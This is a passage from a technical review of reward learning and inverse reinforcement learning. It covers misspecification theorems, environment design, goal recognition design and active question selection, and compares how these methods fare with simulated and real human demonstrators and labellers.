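They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour. This is the average, over the actions the person takes, of the logarithm of the real probability divided by the assumed one. In the gravel maze, the divergence is 0 for someone who doesn't mind gravel and errs 5% of the time, as the learner assumes. For someone who always takes the long route, it is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true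 and inferred values of the parameters that define it.

A discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the power of an engine. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, yet the learner's reward error would be more than half the largest possible. The demonstrations consist of this person's most likely actions, so the error doesn't require an unlucky sample.

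In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward parameter determines whether high or low numbers are better. The learner sees the person pick 1 and infers a preference for high numbers. The person actually prefers low numbers but tends to pick numbers in a tiny range around 1 anyway. This range can be so narrow that it barely affects the divergence between the learner's model and the person's behavior, even though it contains the only choice the learner saw.

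The construction works only with continuous actions, because only then can the range be arbitrarily narrow. It also has to place the person's quirk exactly where the data happen to be. Hong and colleagues therefore consider such a case unlikely in practice. That seems reasonable for quirks unrelated to the learner's choices, but it is less reassuring for environment design, where those choices could repeatedly lead the learner to the places where people behave oddly.

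The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the reward error:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E_{s∼w\*}[ KL( π\*(· | s) ‖ π̃(· | s) ) ]

Here θ\* and θ̃ are the true and inferred reward parameters, π\* is the person's real behaviour, and π̃ is the learner's model of it. The left side averages over possible sets of demonstrations, and the right side averages over the states the person visits, weighted by how often they visit them (w\*). Halving the model's average error in those states halves the limit on the reward error.

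The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. For every action in every state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. If the curve is almost flat, behaviour reveals little about the reward, c is small, and the limit is too high to be useful.

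This condition can fail even in simple environments. In one example, a person stands in the middle of a 3×3 grid, and going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Strictly speaking, the condition also fails in any state where the reward makes no difference to behaviour. Hong and colleagues suspect that a weaker condition would be enough. They also assume that a learner with the correct model could identify the true reward uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguity discussed at the start.

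They also derive upper limits on the divergence for two biases, a mistaken idea of what actions do and a discount factor that is too low. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the multipliers can be very large. With the settings of their gridworld (five actions, a reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the multiplier for mistaken transitions is 75,000. The result guarantees that the error eventually shrinks as the model improves, but not that the error is small for any realistic bias.

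Other theoretical work is more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the Boltzmann model tolerates several kinds of misspecification. However, it does not tolerate even a slight error about transitions or the discount factor, the two biases that Hong and colleagues analyse. The disagreement probably comes from the extra conditions in the encouraging theorem and different ways of measuring reward error.

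### The gridworld and Lunar Lander tests

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the effects of ordinary biases match the first theorem or the second more closely. Their gridworlds had a distant goal worth 3, a closer stopping point worth 1, and lava that trapped anyone who fell in. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The learner assumed an unbiased Boltzmann demonstrator and inferred the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping point. In all three layouts, a small divergence from the assumed demonstrator produced a small reward error.

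In Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. One group of simulated players misjudged the engines' power, and another had not finished learning the game. The reward error again stayed small when the divergence was small, even though the actions were continuous and the theorem therefore allowed a large error.

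For the human test, the researchers recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten players, then gave the learner a series of models that ranged from a near-optimal player to that imitation policy. The reward error was smaller when the model was closer to the imitation policy.

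This is useful evidence that a bias taken from real play need not be disastrous. However, the demonstrators came from the researchers' own laboratory and the wider AI group at Berkeley, and the learner never learned from any of them individually. Pooling ten people's recordings can also turn repeated mistakes into independent ones. If three of the ten players always missed the opening in the gravel maze, a policy fitted to everyone's routes would miss it at random about three times in ten. At the end of the series, the learner's model was identical to the policy it observed, so learner and demonstrator again shared the same formula.

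These tests used fixed environments. Hong and colleagues don't discuss environment design, but their theorem suggests how it could matter, because the model's error counts only in the states the person visits. Suppose the model is exactly right except at a wall with an easily missed opening, where the divergence is 3.0. If a person makes 1% of their decisions there, the average divergence is 0.03. If the learner designs mazes that raise the share to 20%, the average becomes 0.6 and the limit on the reward error is 20 times as high, although neither the person nor the model has changed. Design could also lower this limit by leading people to places where the model is accurate, or by making behaviour depend more sharply on the reward, which would increase c.

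A small error in the learned reward does not guarantee low regret. Hong and colleagues chose not to give a bound on performance in new environments, because some environments magnify small differences between the true and learned rewards.

### How a simulation can understate a method

A simulation can also make a method look worse than it is. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, discuss active learning for language tasks such as classifying texts. Researchers usually simulate it by hiding the labels in a dataset that people have already labelled, then revealing each label when the learner selects that example. In many such experiments, the examples the learner selected have been no better than random ones.

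Margatina and Aletras suggest that the datasets may be part of the problem. Published datasets are often carefully cleaned, so their examples are fairly similar. A random sample then covers the range well, and a clever selection rule has little to improve on. Other datasets contain mislabelled or nonsensical examples, and a learner that looks for difficult cases tends to select them. In a real project, someone could notice and remove them. In one study they cite, active learning recovered and beat random selection once the researchers removed such outliers.

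Margatina and Aletras also give reasons why simulation might overstate the benefits of active learning. Researchers often start the learner with a balanced set of labels, which they could not arrange if the labels were really unknown. A fixed dataset also doesn't reflect changes in language over time. Examples chosen to suit one model may be a poor training set for the next. Simulations treat every example as equally quick to label, although examples that are hard for the learner are often hard for people to label too. On balance, Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulation understates the benefits, but they present this as a hypothesis and call for experiments to test it.

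This argument applies only partly to reward learning. The labels in these datasets mostly came from people originally, so the simulation mainly misrepresents the supply of examples, not the way people answer. In environment design, the nearest equivalent to that supply is the set of environments the learner can choose from. If researchers build 20 similar mazes, random selection will do nearly as well as environment design, and the test will understate what environment design could achieve with a more varied set.

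A person's behaviour may also reveal more about their preferences than the program's does. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who is about to merge behind slower traffic. A driver who plans far ahead does the same thing whether or not they care much about speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like going fast, which reveals their preference. In small random tasks with 30-step demonstrations, all but one of the types of bias that Chan and colleagues simulated could, at the right strength, lead to better inferences than perfect rationality.

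The learner can benefit from the bias only if its model of the demonstrator includes it. People can also help in ways that don't require this, for instance by choosing a more revealing demonstration than a program would. Sometimes replacing simulated feedback with real feedback makes little difference. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a method that learns from ratings performed about as well with eight participants' ratings as with simulated ones.

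## What happened when real people acted in designed environments?

No published experiment appears to have used an environment-design method for IRL to choose environments for human demonstrators. But researchers have tested people in environments designed to reveal which of two or more goals a person is pursuing, and in others designed to improve people's decisions. The researchers set the participants' task, so they knew what each person was trying to do.

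### Making a goal show early

Goal recognition design means changing an environment so that an observer can tell as early as possible which goal someone is pursuing. The Yeoh Lab's page *goal recognition* gives the example of a tutoring program, where designers could change the order or type of questions to reveal a student's misunderstanding sooner. A goal is a simple reward function that gives a reward in one place and nothing elsewhere, so working out which of several possible goals someone is pursuing is a small version of the IRL problem.

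Researchers usually measure how hard it is to recognise a person's goal by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps the person can take before their goal becomes clear. For two goals, *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it as the length of the longest opening sequence of moves that appears in plans for both.

Suppose a grid has three rows and four columns. A person starts at the left end of the middle row and is heading for either the top right or bottom right corner. Reaching either corner takes three moves to the right and one up or down. The person could make all three moves to the right before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3. If a designer blocks the square immediately to the right of the start, the person has to go up or down first, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0. Both corners are still four moves away. Blocking the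 second square to the right instead would give a value of 1.

These values assume that people take shortest routes. In the first redesigned grid, someone heading for the top corner who carelessly steps down will look like someone heading for the bottom corner. In the original grid, many people might turn early and reveal their goal, in which case the redesign would gain little.

### How people moved in a small grid

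Most earlier work on the problem assumed that agents take the shortest route or depart from it only a limited number of times. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works with any model of behaviour, including one learned from people. A journal version, *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents Using Machine Learning*, followed in 2025.

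To calculate worst-case distinctiveness, a designer has to work out a route to every goal, then repeat this for every change considered. Kasumba and colleagues instead trained a neural network on simulated grids to estimate worst-case distinctiveness from the layout. Their method blocks or clears one square at a time, using the network to find the change that should help most.

The researchers first needed a model of how people move, so they recruited 200 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker played 15 navigation games on a 6×6 grid with randomly placed obstacles. The researchers trained a second neural network to predict a person's next move, using the moves of 160 workers for training, 20 for tuning and 20 for testing. It predicted 84% of the test moves, compared with 71% for a model that takes a shortest path to the goal.

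Kasumba and colleagues conclude that people deviate significantly from optimal behaviour. The 71% figure probably overstates how far they deviate, because there are often several shortest paths. In an empty grid, a goal five squares to the right and two up has 21 equally short routes. The shortest-path model predicts only one of them, so its prediction can be wrong even when the person made no mistake.

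The 13-point improvement still implies that the learned model picked up regularities that Boltzmann noise leaves out, such as a shared preference among equally short routes or mistakes that many people make in the same situation. A Boltzmann model's most likely action is always the one with the highest value, so its best guesses would be no more accurate than the shortest-path model's, apart from ties.

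Such a preference can reveal a goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who could be walking to a grocery store in the northeast or to work in the southeast. Two routes to the store are equally quick, but this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who knows this habit can infer that they are going to work, while an observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes can't tell where they are going. In simulated tests with such habits, policies learned from past trajectories recognised goals almost perfectly, while a method that assumed optimal behaviour did little better than chance. However, the researchers constructed the training and test trajectories in the same way, so the test has the same weakness as simulations in which the learner already has the right model.

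It is also unclear how hard the Mechanical Turk workers were trying. The training set contains about 70,000 decisions, or around 29 per game, although any two squares in an empty 6×6 grid are at most ten moves apart. Unless the count includes something besides moves, many workers must have wandered. Kasumba and colleagues paid about $16 an hour and mention no bonus for short routes. A model fitted to careless play might predict other Mechanical Turk workers well but be less accurate for people with a stake in the outcome.

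### Designing for optimal people and for real ones

In the second experiment, Kasumba and colleagues generated 30 new grids at random and prepared four versions of each. They allowed up to 20 changes per grid, which is a lot for 36 squares.

| Version | How the researchers chose the changes | Behaviour they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | No changes | None |
| Greedy | The single change with the largest estimated benefit, repeated | Learned human model |
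| Designed for optimal behaviour | The new method | A shortest path |
| Designed for real behaviour | The new method | Learned human model |

The paper reports recruiting 200 workers for this experiment too and assigning each at random to one version, which would put about 50 in each group. An appendix gives 200 as the total, so it is unclear whether some people took part in both experiments. Each worker played all 30 grids and was randomly assigned one of two goals in each. The screen showed the other goal as an ordinary blocked square, so the workers didn't know which goals an observer would be trying to tell apart.

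The researchers first measured how much the workers' actions overlapped. Within each grid, they paired every worker who had one goal with every worker who had the other and counted the actions each pair had in common. With the new method, at least a quarter of these counts were zero. Grids designed for the learned human model generally produced the least overlap of the four versions.

The second measure was how accurately a program could infer the goal from the first part of a worker's moves. The program initially treated the possible goals as equally likely, then updated those probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the learned human model to estimate how likely each move was. Inference again worked best in the grids designed for the learned human model. Kasumba and colleagues show both results as graphs but report no average difference or statistical test in the text, so it is hard to say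 how large the advantage was.

The comparison between the last two versions is the most useful part of the experiment for anyone designing environments for reward learning. Both versions used the same starting grids, search method and limit on changes, and differed only in the assumed behaviour. Real people then acted in both, so any systematic difference in the results shows how much is lost by designing for an optimal person when the environment is for a real one. A simulation can't measure this loss, because someone has to program the simulated person's departures from optimal behaviour. The result suggests that there is some loss, and that a designer can avoid part of it by watching people first.

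The second measure is harder to interpret because the program used the learned human model for inference even in the grids designed for optimal behaviour. A designer who believed that people take shortest paths would presumably interpret their moves that way too, and make further errors, so in this respect the comparison understates the harm from the assumption. On the other hand, one set of grids was designed so that the learned model's routes to the two goals would separate early, and using the same model for inference may have favoured those grids. The count of overlapping actions avoids both problems because it uses no model of behaviour.

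Several other features limit what the experiment says about environment design for IRL:

- The observer had to distinguish two known goals, whereas an IRL learner may have to estimate a value for every square.
- The grids were small, and people may behave differently in larger ones.
- The rival assumption was optimal behaviour. A Boltzmann model with a suitable β would at least have expected mistakes, and a design based on it might have done nearly as well as the one based on human data.
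- The researchers designed every grid in advance for people in general. An IRL learner designs each environment in response to what one person has already done, so an early misreading can affect its later choices.

### Designing an environment to change decisions

Two of the same researchers had already run an experiment with human participants, reported in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022). They altered environments to improve people's decisions, not to find out what people wanted. The designer could either change the rewards in advance or nudge people at the moment of decision with a small extra payment for taking a particular action.

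Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes people plan far ahead can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the benefit the right model would have produced. Suppose the designer puts one large reward at the end of a long corridor. A far-sighted person would walk to it, but someone who looks only one step ahead would never set off. Spreading the same amount along the corridor as a trail of small rewards would have worked better.

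Yu and Ho use the Boltzmann formula for computational convenience. If a person always takes the best action, most small changes in reward have no effect on behaviour, but some have a sudden, large effect, which makes it hard to search for improvements step by step. A Boltzmann chooser's behaviour changes smoothly. Yu and Ho set β to 3 in their simulations for this purpose.

Three hundred Mechanical Turk workers each played six games on a 10×10 grid and earned bonuses based on the rewards they collected. Yu and Ho made the workers short-sighted by showing them only the rewards within one, two or three squares. One group played the original games, another played with modified rewards, and a third saw messages offering a possible bonus for moving in a certain direction.

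| | Original games | Modified rewards | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (points) | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Cost of the changes (points) | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that matched the short-sighted model | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that matched the far-sighted model | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

After subtracting the costs, each kind of design gained about 69 points. The designer and the worker wanted the same thing, so a designer who assumed that workers were far-sighted would have left the games unchanged. The original games therefore show how many points are lost by making that assumption. The loss was large partly because Yu and Ho created the bias themselves and knew what it was, so the experiment doesn't show how much people lose through their own short-sightedness.

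The designs worked even though the short-sighted model failed to predict almost half of the moves in the modified-reward group. This is encouraging for designers who have only a rough model of people, but such a model may be less adequate for reward learning. A designer who wants to steer people succeeds if everyone goes the same way, but their moves then reveal little about what each person wants. Environment design for IRL has to make people with different rewards act differently, and the learner has to interpret the difference correctly.

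### Later tests with people

A few weeks before Kasumba and colleagues reported what they believed was the first human experiment on environment design for goal recognition, a study of human-robot teamwork with much the same aim came out. In *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Tung, Roncone and two colleagues (2024) rearranged shared workspaces so that a robot could predict sooner what a person was reaching for or walking towards. Their method moves objects and adds virtual obstacles, which a person working with a real robot sees through augmented reality. It scores each layout by how confidently an observer could pick out the right goal at each stage of the task, assuming that people tend to take efficient routes.

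In one of Tung and Roncone's two experiments, 20 Mechanical Turk workers played a single-player version of Overcooked in four kitchens, in random order. One kitchen was a typical random layout, and another minimised the distance a player had to walk. The researchers used maximum entropy IRL to learn the cost of different positions from the players' moves, then used those costs to predict each player's next goal. In the other experiment, people picked up objects at a table beside a robot arm, and the researchers used a different prediction model. They report that their layouts with virtual obstacles led to more accurate predictions from less training data.

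The Overcooked experiment is probably the closest to a human test of environment design for IRL, since the researchers applied a Boltzmann-style learner to people's behaviour in designed environments. It suggests that such a learner can benefit from design even when the data come from people. But the researchers scored the learner on predicting where players would go next, which a learner can do well without recovering what the players want. They also chose the kitchens before play began, so the learner never used one player's behaviour to choose the next kitchen.

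*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses environments as it learns, but people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating. The method adapts environment design for IRL to these comparisons. In each round, it samples several possible rewards from its current beliefs, computes the best trajectory for each, and looks for the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It repeats this in different imagined environments, for example by changing a delivery robot's route from grass to gravel, and shows the person the best pair it finds. Like most simulations, it interprets the answers using the Boltzmann formula, with β equal to 1.

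Tung and colleagues report that, across simulations and a user study, their method learned rewards more accurately and from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that users rated it more highly. This is direct evidence that a reward-learning method that includes environment design can work with people. However, the participants only judged routes that the computer had already found, so they could not miss an opening in a wall or get lost in an unfamiliar maze.

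## What happened when active-learning methods put their questions to real people?

Researchers have run more user studies of active learning than of environment design, but few of these studies isolate the effect of choosing the questions. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) studied the closely related decision of when the learner should stop asking, and tested their method on both simulated and real demonstrators.

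### Deciding when to stop

After each demonstration, the learner updates its posterior using the Boltzmann formula and finds the best policy for the most probable reward. It then samples other rewards from the posterior and calculates that policy's regret under each, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is as bad as acting at random. In the user study, it stopped once the regret was at most 0.3 for 95% of the posterior, with a margin for sampling error.

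Trinh and colleagues compared this with two simpler rules. The convergence rule stops when three demonstrations in a row leave the policy unchanged. The validation rule sets aside every fifth demonstration and stops when the policy agrees with all the ones set aside.

Eleven people from a university campus tried every rule in a gridworld and a driving task, without knowing which rule was in use. For each demonstration, they picked a state and showed the right action there. The researchers gave them a reward function for the gridworld, but for driving the participants wrote their own by putting weights on lanes, collisions and dirt. They then watched the learned policy and rated how well it matched what they intended, on a scale from 1 to 5.

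| | Regret rule | Convergence rule | Validation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than either alternative in both tasks. The ratings did not differ significantly, but with 11 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

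The regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than it had in simulation. The simulated demonstrator picked states at random and always showed an optimal action. People gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the gridworld and 8% of the time in driving, even though they had written the driving rewards themselves. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people made up for their mistakes by choosing more informative states.

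A learner can also stop early because it has misread a mistake and become too confident. The high ratings suggest this was uncommon. The researchers had the participants' reward functions, so they could have checked more directly by calculating regret, but they report only ratings and the number of demonstrations.

In simulated versions of these tasks, the convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the regret rule, although it often stopped before the policy was good enough. With people, it needed two to three times as many as the regret rule. Perhaps informative demonstrations kept changing the policy, so the rule kept requiring more. The simulations tested several settings of each rule, but the user study tested only one, which may explain part of the reversal.

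In a separate test, Trinh and colleagues let the learner choose the state for each demonstration. It picked the state where its policy might have the most regret, again judged at the 95% level. This method used about 13% fewer states than random selection, but all the demonstrators were simulated. The selection rule comes from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which included human demonstrations in a driving experiment. Its researchers gave those demonstrations themselves and had no true reward to score the result against.

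The 13% saving may not carry over to people. If letting people choose the states already reduces the number of demonstrations by more than half, a rule that is slightly better than random selection could be worse than letting them choose.

### Choosing where a demonstration starts

Hou and Eiben (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, compared a learner's choices of demonstrations with people's own. Their learner already has the reward function, so this is not reward learning. The demonstrations help it learn a policy faster by trial and error. The task was to steer to a fixed goal without hitting anything.

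The learner attempts the task from many starting positions and records the errors in its predictions of future reward during each attempt. When an attempt's errors are unusually large, the learner requests a complete demonstration from the recent starting position with the largest errors. One competing method collects all the demonstrations before training, from positions the demonstrator chooses. Another gives the demonstrator control partway through an attempt, for only the next few steps.

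A path-planning program provided the simulated demonstrations. When the demonstrator had to choose the starting position, the program picked one uniformly at random. Eighteen people then did the same task with a joystick, giving 60 demonstrations for each method, or an equal number of steps for the method that hands over control. The table shows how many training steps, in thousands, the learner needed to reach expert performance.

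| Demonstrator | Learner chooses the start | Demonstrator chooses the start | Learner hands over control midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-planning program | 40 | 97 | 80 |
| People | 54 | 93 | 69 |

With the simulated demonstrator, the learner that chose its own starting positions needed 59% fewer steps than when the demonstrator chose them, and 50% fewer than the method that hands over control. With people, the reductions were 42% and 22%, both still statistically significant.

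People's choices explain little of the first reduction, since they were barely better than the program's random choices (93 against 97). Most of the reduction came from the active method needing more steps with human demonstrations. Half of the 18 participants said they had tried to spread the starting positions evenly, and only four had looked for critical ones. In the gridworld study, by contrast, people seemed to choose well. It may be easier to see which action reveals a reward than to guess where a trial-and-error learner is struggling.

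The comparison has some weaknesses. The method that let the demonstrator choose starting positions also used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the 42% can't be attributed to that choice alone. Training ended after 100,000 steps, which may have cut off the slowest runs. Nobody tested random starting positions with people.

Letting the learner choose was easier for participants. It took less than half as long as choosing for themselves, and they rated its mental demand at 4.6 on average, compared with 9.1 when they chose and 8.3 when the learner handed over control.

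In a follow-up, *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), Hou and Eiben had the learner begin with easy requests, asking first for demonstrations that start near the goal and then for ones that start progressively further away. Twenty-six people used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube past an obstacle. Half used this method and half used the one from 2024.

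With the new method, the median participant took about 60% less time to give ten successful demonstrations and failed 5 times instead of 11. Starting near the goal also makes a demonstration shorter, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Workload ratings did not differ significantly, and many participants complained about the joystick.

Participants then chose ten starting positions themselves. Policies trained on these demonstrations had a median success rate of 90% for the group that had used the new method and 0% for the other. However, each group's demonstrations were given to the algorithm that had guided it, so the difference doesn't show that one group had become better teachers. There is some evidence that people learned from the requests, since 54% of the first group said they had switched to increasingly difficult positions.

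Before the user study, Hou and Eiben compared the algorithms using recorded demonstrations from one human expert. They didn't use a simulated demonstrator, so this study can't show whether simulation would have overstated the gain.

The findings about time, effort and failed attempts probably carry over to reward learning, because the person's job is much the same. The reduction in training steps is less likely to carry over, because a learner that already has the reward function can recover from a poor demonstration through trial and error, while a reward learner treats that demonstration as evidence of what the person wants.

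### Asking questions that people can answer

Comparison questions avoid clumsy demonstrations, but people have to be able to tell the options apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a flaw in volume removal, a popular rule for selecting the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the candidate rewards. They prove that a question with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score. Under the Boltzmann formula, each answer has a probability of one half whatever the reward, so by the rule's calculation the answer should eliminate half the probability, even though it reveals nothing. In practice, computers usually select a different question, but its options are often nearly the same.

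Information gain avoids this problem. For a question Q with answer q and a reward R, it is

I = H(q | Q) − E_R[ H(q | R, Q) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is how uncertain the answer would still be if the learner knew the reward. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0. If half of the candidate rewards clearly favour one trajectory and the other half clearly favour the other, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Volume removal gives these two questions the same score.

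With 100 simulated users, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks. Fifteen people answered questions about simulated driving and object tossing, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. Each person got 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the information-gain options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

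Information gain therefore kept its advantage over volume removal with real people, although the researchers couldn't measure the size of that advantage because they didn't know the participants' true rewards. They didn't ask people random questions. In simulation, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so much of the reason its questions were easier may be that the volume-removal questions were hard.

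*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiment again and adds another on the Fetch robot. Fifteen people used two systems to teach the robot to reach for a goal. One system learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration followed by 15 comparison questions. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both systems would learn a simulated person's reward about equally well.

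Real participants judged that the robot trained partly with questions did the task better than the one trained only on demonstrations, and they would rather use that system again. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. The demonstration-only system also tended to put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle, so when a new layout put the obstacle closer, the robot sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

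The benefit of questions did not appear in the simulation, apparently because the simulated person could demonstrate without difficulty. But this benefit comes from asking for comparisons instead of more demonstrations, not from choosing the comparisons well. Participants did not find the system with questions significantly easier (p = 0.297). That system used volume removal and took about 45 seconds to produce each question. Several participants complained about the wait, and one found it hard to understand what the questions were for.

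*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) added a question to each comparison, asking which feature, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most to the choice. Ten people answered 20 driving comparisons with the feature question and 20 without it. In new scenes, they chose the behaviour learned with the feature questions 74% of the time. These questions had also helped with simulated users, whether their answers were perfect or noisy. Both conditions used volume removal to select questions, so the study tests the kind of question, not active selection.

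A small pilot study estimated β for real people at 1.6 for ordinary comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with a feature question. If two options differ in reward by 0.5, someone with a β of 1.6 picks the better one 69% of the time, and someone with a β of 5.65 picks it 94% of the time. The selection rule may have caused some of the gap between the two estimates, because with feature questions it favoured pairs that differed in only a few ways. Either way, people's β seems to depend on the question, whereas most simulated people have the same β for every question.

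Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know" to the feature question. In simulations with one true reward, this option raised the probability the learner assigned to rewards close to the true one from 0.6 to at least 0.8. When the learner also allowed for such answers in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers attribute this drop to a poor fit between the more accurate user model and volume removal.

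### Random questions and people

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) included a random condition. A simulated car asks questions while it drives, such as whether to slow down or move to the right. Under the proposed method, it asks only when the answer is likely to improve its next decisions enough to justify the interruption. In one comparison condition, it asks when it is very uncertain about the value of its best action, and in the other, it asks at random moments. Both comparison conditions offer the two actions that currently look best, so the random condition randomises only the timing of the questions.

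Twenty-two people stated their preferred lane and speed, then answered questions over five drives with each method. For each person, the researchers measured only whichever of the two that person cared about more.

| | Value of the answer | Uncertainty | Random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Immediate repeats of a question | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
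| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Reasonable options" (out of 7) | 4.95 | 4.82 | 3.41 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.36 | 4.73 | 4.32 |

In simulation, the new method had scored higher than the other two methods while asking fewer questions, and it also did better than both with real people. Participants rated it significantly better than asking at random moments on all five statements they judged, including the two in the table. It was rated significantly better than the uncertainty rule only for asking at important points. The difference in lane-keeping could easily be due to chance.

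The uncertainty rule's results are a reason not to assume that every active method will beat random questions. More than four-fifths of its questions repeated the one before, and the car ended up further from people's preferred speed than with random timing, though that difference may be due to chance. Like the rule that kept choosing the jail square, it kept selecting questions where uncertainty was high, whether or not another answer would help.

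Tung and colleagues tested the environment-design method described at the end of the previous section by asking each participant six questions per task. Participants gave it a median mental workload rating of 1.83, compared with 2.33 and 2.67 for the two rival methods, and found its questions easier to judge. Changing the environment therefore does not seem to have made the questions more confusing.

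An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), used ten simulated users. Compared with the best competing method, its method reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in one task and 97% in the other, but raised the accuracy of the resulting policy by only 5 and 1 percentage points. Even if real people's answers improved the reward as much, they might hardly notice a difference in the robot's behaviour.

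### Simulated and human gains compared

Researchers often use only simulations to isolate the effect of how questions are chosen. For example, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) compares active and random sampling in simulation, with the rest of the method fixed, then uses a separate user study to capture effects that simulation can't. Of the studies in this section, only the 2024 navigation study gives figures that allow the same calculation for simulated and real people. For the other studies, the table shows how much of the comparison is available.

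| Comparison | Gain with simulated people | Gain with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and Eiben, navigation: learner or demonstrator chooses the start | 59% fewer training steps | 42% fewer training steps |
| Hou and Eiben, navigation: full demonstrations from chosen starts or handing over control midway | 50% fewer training steps | 22% fewer training steps |
| Myers and colleagues: chosen or random moments | Higher score with fewer questions | 30% smaller speed difference, 6% fewer questions |
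| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019: information gain or volume removal | Faster learning in all four tasks | Easier questions and preferred behaviour; no measure of reward error |
| Trinh and colleagues: chosen or random states | 13% fewer states | Not tested |

In the navigation study, the gain from active learning fell by more than a quarter in one comparison and by more than half in the other when people replaced the simulated demonstrator. Noisier human demonstrations may not explain the drop, because noise doesn't always reduce the benefit of active learning. In their simulations of wearable robots, Park and Collins found that noise increased the savings from choosing questions. Several things also changed at once between the navigation study's simulated and human demonstrations, including how well the demonstrator steered and, in one condition, who picked the starting positions. Having people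 give demonstrations from randomly drawn positions would separate the effect of their steering from the effect of their choice of positions.

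## How much performance is lost when people replace synthetic labellers?

The effect of replacing a program with people can be tested more cleanly with comparisons and ratings than with demonstrations, because labellers judge behaviour but don't have to produce it. Researchers can collect labels for similar clips of behaviour from people and from a program, train a policy on each set, and score both policies by the reward the program used. The difference between the scores is the performance lost or gained by using people.

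Most of these experiments use preference-based reinforcement learning. A policy attempts a task, a labeller chooses the better of two short clips of its attempts, and a neural network learns a reward function that predicts these choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The policy then trains on the learned reward, and the next clips usually come from its new attempts.

The results should carry over best to methods that ask people questions, since they show how much performance drops when people's judgments depart from a known reward. They are less relevant to environment design, where people usually have to act for themselves. They also don't measure the gain from active learning, since none of these studies had people answer both actively chosen and random questions.

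### Early comparisons on robots and Atari games

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compared contractors with a synthetic labeller that always preferred the clip with more reward. The contractors answered 700 questions on each of eight simulated robotics tasks, and their 700 labels were worth roughly 350 to 700 synthetic ones. But human labels worked better than synthetic ones on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, apparently because the contractors had been asked to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright.

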